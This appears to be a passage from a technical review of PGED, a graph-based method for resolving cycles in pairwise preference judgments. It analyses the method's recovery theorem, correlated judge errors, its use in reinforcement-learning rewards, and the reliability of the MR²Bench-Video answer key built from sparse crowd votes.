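The greedy method doesn't always break cycles by removing the least total weight. Suppose five judges compare three responses and often declare ties, so that A→B gets five votes, B→C two and C→A three. Removing B→C takes away the least weight and gives the order C, A, B. But A has the largest difference between outgoing and incoming weight (+2, against +1 for C), so the greedy method puts A first. It then removes C→A and gives the order A, B, C, which puts C last instead of first.

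Small graphs don't need this shortcut. An exact method takes roughly n × 2ⁿ steps for n items (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026, *Close and Sort*). For 19 responses, that is about ten million steps, which a computer can do quickly.

The choice of what to minimise matters too. Liu, Chen and Yan give an example with six weighted edges: C→A (25), A→B (15), A→D (8), D→C (6), B→C (5) and B→D (2). Two orders are each the best by one standard:

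| Order | Edges reversed | Weight reversed |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C | 1 | 25 |
| C, A, B, D | 2 | 11 |

Reversing as few edges as possible puts C last, while reversing as little weight as possible puts C first. Each weight in this example is the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the first item beats the second. If the comparisons are independent, the order that reverses the least weight then has the highest likelihood. PGED's vote counts are a rougher measure of how sure the judges are.

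### What the recovery theorem requires

Hu and colleagues prove that with enough judges, the repaired graph will very probably contain every edge of the true one. If each judge gets an edge right more often than wrong, the right direction builds a lead as more judges vote, and removing the wrong direction discards fewer votes.

The proof assumes that the judges make independent errors at the same rate. It also assumes that where the true graph has no edge, a judge who reports a preference is equally likely to favor either response. Finally, it assumes that the algorithm removes the least possible weight. The greedy version doesn't guarantee this, and Hu and colleagues prove only that it runs quickly and leaves no cycles.

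When the true graph is a full ranking with m edges, and each of N judges is right with probability 0.5 + ε, the theorem becomes:

P(the result contains every true edge) ≥ 1 − 2m × exp(−Nε²/2)

With ten responses, the graph has 45 edges. If each judge is right 70% of the time, ε is 0.2, and it takes about 375 judges to guarantee a 95% chance of recovering the whole ranking. With fewer than 225 judges, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Hu and colleagues mostly use three or four. A majority of three such judges would be right on 78% of pairs, so about ten of the 45 majority preferences would be wrong before any repair. The theorem explains why adding judges helps, but it doesn't show that three are enough.

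The result can also contain edges that the true graph lacks. The proof relies on the repair keeping one direction for every pair, including pairs that the true graph leaves undecided. In a Pareto graph like those of IF-RewardBench, two responses may each meet a constraint that the other misses. PGED could recover every real edge in such a graph and still add a false one between those two responses.

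### How a shared bias defeats the repair

Suppose A is better than B but B is longer, and each judge picks the longer response 70% of the time in such pairs. Each judge is then right only 30% of the time, so the theorem's main condition fails. Adding judges makes the wrong edge more likely. A majority of three judges picks B 78% of the time, and a majority of nine picks it 90% of the time. If every judge always prefers the longer response, there are no cycles and PGED has nothing to remove.

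Shared errors are common among judge models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 items with known labels and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of any two. A standard formula converts the number of judges k and this correlation ρ into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For nine judges this gives about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The judges were assigning labels such as "contradiction", not comparing responses, so the correlation may be different for preferences. Even so, no repair based on cycles can correct an edge that every judge agrees on.

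### The evidence for PGED

Hu and colleagues tested PGED on models from 2024. They first had judges compare ten responses to each question. GPT-4o's graphs contained a cycle for 64% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 38% of the mathematics problems in MATH. Choosing the better response in each pair at random would almost always produce a cycle. Some of GPT-4o's cycles may have been harmless. If several of the ten programs work, a judge has little reason to prefer one over another, and a cycle among them doesn't affect whether the chosen program works.

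In the main experiment, Qwen2-72B wrote ten responses to each question, and three small judges (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B) chose the best one:

| Selection method | HumanEval | MATH | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random response | 57.93 | 72.75 | 51.29 |
| Majority voting | 66.18 | 74.77 | 53.73 |
| PGED without removing cycles | 69.25 | 74.29 | 54.87 |
| PGED | 71.86 | 76.57 | 56.98 |

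Removing cycles added 2.11 points to the average. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the gain is about four problems. Several tables in the paper's appendix give PGED's average with the same three judges as 56.05, which would cut the gain to 1.18 points. Removal still helps on all five benchmarks with the lower figures, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Replacing the three small judges with three large ones helped more, raising the average from 56.05 to 60.89.

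This experiment measures only whether the top response is good and does not test the order of the other nine. A second experiment ranked 30 whole models, using their responses to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. With cycle removal, the average correlation with AlpacaEval's ranking rose from 0.707 to 0.725. But AlpacaEval's ranking comes from a judge model, and averaging over hundreds of instructions hides errors on any single one. An answer key for ranking must order several responses to one instruction correctly, and neither experiment shows that PGED does this.

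### Voting with the Graph

*Voting with the Graph*, from October 2025, uses nearly the same greedy removal for a different purpose. Liu, Zhang and colleagues take the comparisons of a single judge, remove the backward edges, and give each response a score:

score = wins − losses, counting only the edges that remain

These scores become the rewards in group-based reinforcement learning. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Before removal, A, B and C each have two wins and one loss, so they get the same score. Removing C→A gives A a score of 2, B a score of 1 and C a score of 0. This order is arbitrary and worse than the tie, because the three edges in the cycle have equal support and the algorithm could just as well have removed A→B or B→C. In larger graphs, other comparisons can show which edge fits worst.

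Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with rewards computed in several ways and tested the results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests:

| How the rewards were computed | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Removing backward edges | 52.9 |
| HodgeRank (scores fitted by least squares) | 52.5 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 |
| Win rates, without repair | 51.6 |
| Removing edges from cycles at random | 51.6 |
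| Reversing edges instead of removing them | 51.0 |

Each score is an average of five runs, and the runs typically varied by about one point. The lead over plain win rates is therefore modest, and the lead over HodgeRank could easily be chance. The repair also can help only when a group has a cycle. Otherwise it removes nothing and gives the same rewards as counting wins and losses. With the judge and prompt from the main experiments, only 6.7% of test sets of four responses had a cycle, though larger training groups would have more.

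A simulation more clearly supports the idea that backward edges tend to be errors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave 8 to 12 responses a known order and simulated a judge that was right on 70% to 90% of pairs. On average, 85% of the edges that the algorithm removed were wrong, compared with 20% of all edges. However, Liu, Zhang and colleagues assumed that errors were independent and didn't report how many wrong edges remained.

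Errors between neighbours are especially likely to remain. If the true order is A, B, C, D and the judge's only mistake is to prefer C to B, its choices form the consistent ranking A, C, B, D. Liu, Zhang and colleagues estimate how many cycles a wrong edge forms with the responses ranked between its two ends:

expected cycles ≈ (d − 1) × p²

Here d is how many places apart the two responses are in the true order, and p is the probability that the judge gets a pair right. With p at 0.8, a mistake on two responses five places apart forms about 2.6 such cycles on average, while a mistake on neighbours forms none. The repair therefore works better on pairs that are far apart than on close pairs, which judges probably find hardest.

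Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real judges make more errors on some questions than on others. They also accept that some cycles reflect real preferences, for instance when responses are good in different ways. In those cases, their method may discard valid judgments.

### MR²Bench-Video: rankings from a crowd

MR²Bench-Video applies PGED to human judgments. It has 497 questions about 489 videos, with responses from 19 models to each question. Crowdworkers watched a video, read the question and two responses, and chose the better response or declared a tie. In all, 1,116 people made about 94,000 judgments.

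Yang, Ma and colleagues merged the annotators' graphs for each question, which gave 57,998 edges. Greedy removal cut these by 22%, to 45,036. They then used a topological sort to put the responses to each question in an order that fits all the remaining edges. After filtering, they kept 495 questions and drew four of the 19 responses to each for the test.

The 22% isn't an error rate. If two people disagree about a pair, the merged graph has an edge in each direction, and the algorithm has to remove at least one of them, regardless of who is right. Wrong judgments that fit the final order stay in the graph. The greedy method may also have removed more edges than necessary.

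Keeping 78% of the edges also doesn't prove that the crowd mostly agreed. For any order, either it or its reverse agrees with at least half of a graph's edges, so the best order would keep at least half even if the judgments were random. *Bouba Beats Kiki* accounts for this by also measuring 50 graphs with the same pairs but random directions. Yang, Ma and colleagues report no such baseline, so we can't tell how far the crowd's consistency exceeds chance.

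### About one judgment per pair

Nineteen responses form 171 pairs, so 497 questions have 84,987. With about 94,000 judgments, each pair of responses received about 1.1 on average.

Each pair has so few votes on a question because the judgments come from *Molmo2* (2026), a report on a family of open models for images and video, which used them to rank whole models. It describes 501 ratings for each pair of models, collected with 450 questions and 51 captioning requests, or one rating per prompt. Five hundred votes are plenty for deciding which of two models people prefer overall, but a ranking for a single question has to rely on the one or two votes that each pair received on that question.

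By comparison, *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, collected 2,696 votes on 750 pairs, or about 3.6 per pair. MR²Bench-Video would need about 306,000 judgments to match that rate.

With so few votes, PGED loses most of its advantage. Nearly every edge has a weight of 1, so the weights don't distinguish doubtful edges from reliable ones, and the algorithm mostly tries to remove as few edges as possible. The theorem doesn't support using PGED here because it relies on many judges voting on the same pairs.

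A single vote per pair also makes it impossible to tell why a cycle exists. Suppose one person prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. One of them may have made a mistake, which we could discover by asking the same people again. They may value different things, which would show up if several people judged each pair. Or the preferences may really be cyclic, so that one careful person comparing all three pairs would produce the same cycle. PGED deletes an edge whichever explanation is correct.

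### How consistent people produce a cyclic majority

More votes per pair wouldn't necessarily remove the cycles. Suppose three annotators each rank three responses consistently but care about different qualities:

| Annotator | Cares most about | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | accuracy | A, B, C |
| 2 | detail | B, C, A |
| 3 | brevity | C, A, B |

By two votes to one, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the same cycle as in the earlier example of three people's rankings. PGED can't resolve the cycle from the votes alone, because each response has three votes for it and three against. Adopting any of the three annotators' rankings would require removing four votes, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties. Adding hundreds more annotators, divided equally among the same three rankings, would not remove the cycle.

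If each annotator sees only one pair, the outcome depends on who sees which. Of the six ways to assign the three pairs to the three annotators, three produce a cycle, and the other three each produce a consistent ranking that matches a different annotator's. People could therefore disagree completely on a question in MR²Bench-Video even if its judgments contain no cycle.

Majority cycles also occur in real data. In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan examined 3,600 sets of comparisons by judge models, each covering seven systems and five questions, and found cycles in some.

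Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method promotes a "majority view" and may treat real disagreement as noise. The problem is worse with one vote per pair, because the deleted vote may be the one most people would have supported.

### When nobody has decided a pair

Forcing a full ranking on every question creates further errors. The 45,036 remaining edges cover 53% of all pairs. Chains of edges order many of the other pairs by transitivity, but some pairs have neither an edge nor a chain.

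Suppose the only edges among five responses are A→B, B→C and D→E. Ten different rankings fit these edges. PGED counts the responses below each one, which gives A a count of 2, B and D a count of 1, and C and E a count of 0. It breaks ties by label, so the ranking is A, B, D, C, E. This places A above D because A has more responses below it, although no comparisons connect the two, even indirectly. A topological sort could return any of the ten rankings, and Yang, Ma and colleagues don't specify how theirs selects one.

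Neighbours in the final ranking are the most likely to be ordered by the sorting procedure rather than by the graph's edges. A chain of edges from one response to another has to pass through a response ranked between them, so only a direct edge can settle the order of two neighbours. If the edges were spread evenly over all pairs, 47% of neighbouring pairs would have no edge, and the sorting procedure would decide the order of about eight of the 18 neighbouring pairs in each ranking.

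This can change which response counts as best. If we draw four of 19 responses at random, the top two are neighbours in the full ranking 21% of the time. If 47% of those neighbouring pairs have no edge, the benchmark's winner is arbitrary on about one question in ten. The share could be higher, because pairs further apart can also lack a chain.

Many of the missing edges are probably ties, which are real findings. The 94,000 judgments produced only 57,998 edges, so about 36,000 judgments were ties or repeated an existing edge. If the crowdworkers judged nearly every pair once, repeats can explain only about 9,000 of these. Roughly a third of the judgments would then be ties, but the final ranking still places one response in each tied pair above the other.

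The benchmark's scores fit this concern. GPT-5 picked the best of four responses on 87.1% of the image questions but only 50.1% of the video questions. On the video questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 49.1%, Gemini 3 Flash 52.3%, and Yang, Ma and colleagues' own small reward model 50.7%. They conclude that judging responses about videos remains difficult. That may well be true, but arbitrary winners would also lower scores and push good judges closer together, because no judge can predict how a program broke a tie. The gap between Claude and Gemini is only about 16 of the 495 video questions. Testing how well new annotators match the rankings would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

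### Repairing the graph or asking people again

Automatic repair takes almost no time or money and is repeatable, but it adds no evidence. If A→B, B→C and C→A each have one vote, no algorithm can identify which vote is wrong.

Asking four more people about each pair could show which edge to drop, if any. If the totals are 5–0 for A over B, 5–0 for B over C and 3–2 for C over A, the ranking A, B, C is well supported, and C→A is the obvious edge to drop. If all three totals are 3–2, the responses are probably close in quality or people's tastes differ, and the answer key should leave the pairs undecided.

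New votes are most useful for neighbours in the proposed ranking, because transitivity can't determine their order. MR²Bench-Video has 8,946 neighbouring pairs (18 for each of 497 questions). Three more votes on each would take about 27,000 judgments, or 29% of the original number. Crowdworkers could also judge the 12,962 removed edges again, which would show how often the algorithm had discarded a preference that most people share.

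Other projects already focus comparisons on the most informative pairs. *RAVEN-Eval* (2026), another study of video generators, prioritizes models with similar ratings and models with few comparisons so far, and stops only once the ranking is stable. Hu and colleagues tried a similar approach with judge models, using half the comparison budget on random pairs and the rest on the pairs whose order was most uncertain. With half of all possible comparisons, the average selection score was 54.91, compared with 56.05 for all comparisons and 51.29 for choosing a response at random. Half the comparisons therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement over random choice.

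An answer key can also leave some pairs unranked. Selective Preference Aggregation, one of the methods that Hu and colleagues compare with PGED, produces a partial order that leaves disputed pairs unranked. It averaged 53.91 in their selection experiment, below PGED's 56.98, but that experiment requires a single winner for every question and so gives no credit for abstaining. In a benchmark for judges, omitting a disputed pair only makes the test slightly smaller, while including an arbitrary edge can cause a good judge to be marked wrong. In IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues kept an edge only if both reviewers approved it. The equivalent for MR²Bench-Video would be to keep the ties and publish the 45,036 edges as a partial order, with a full ranking only for questions where new votes support one.
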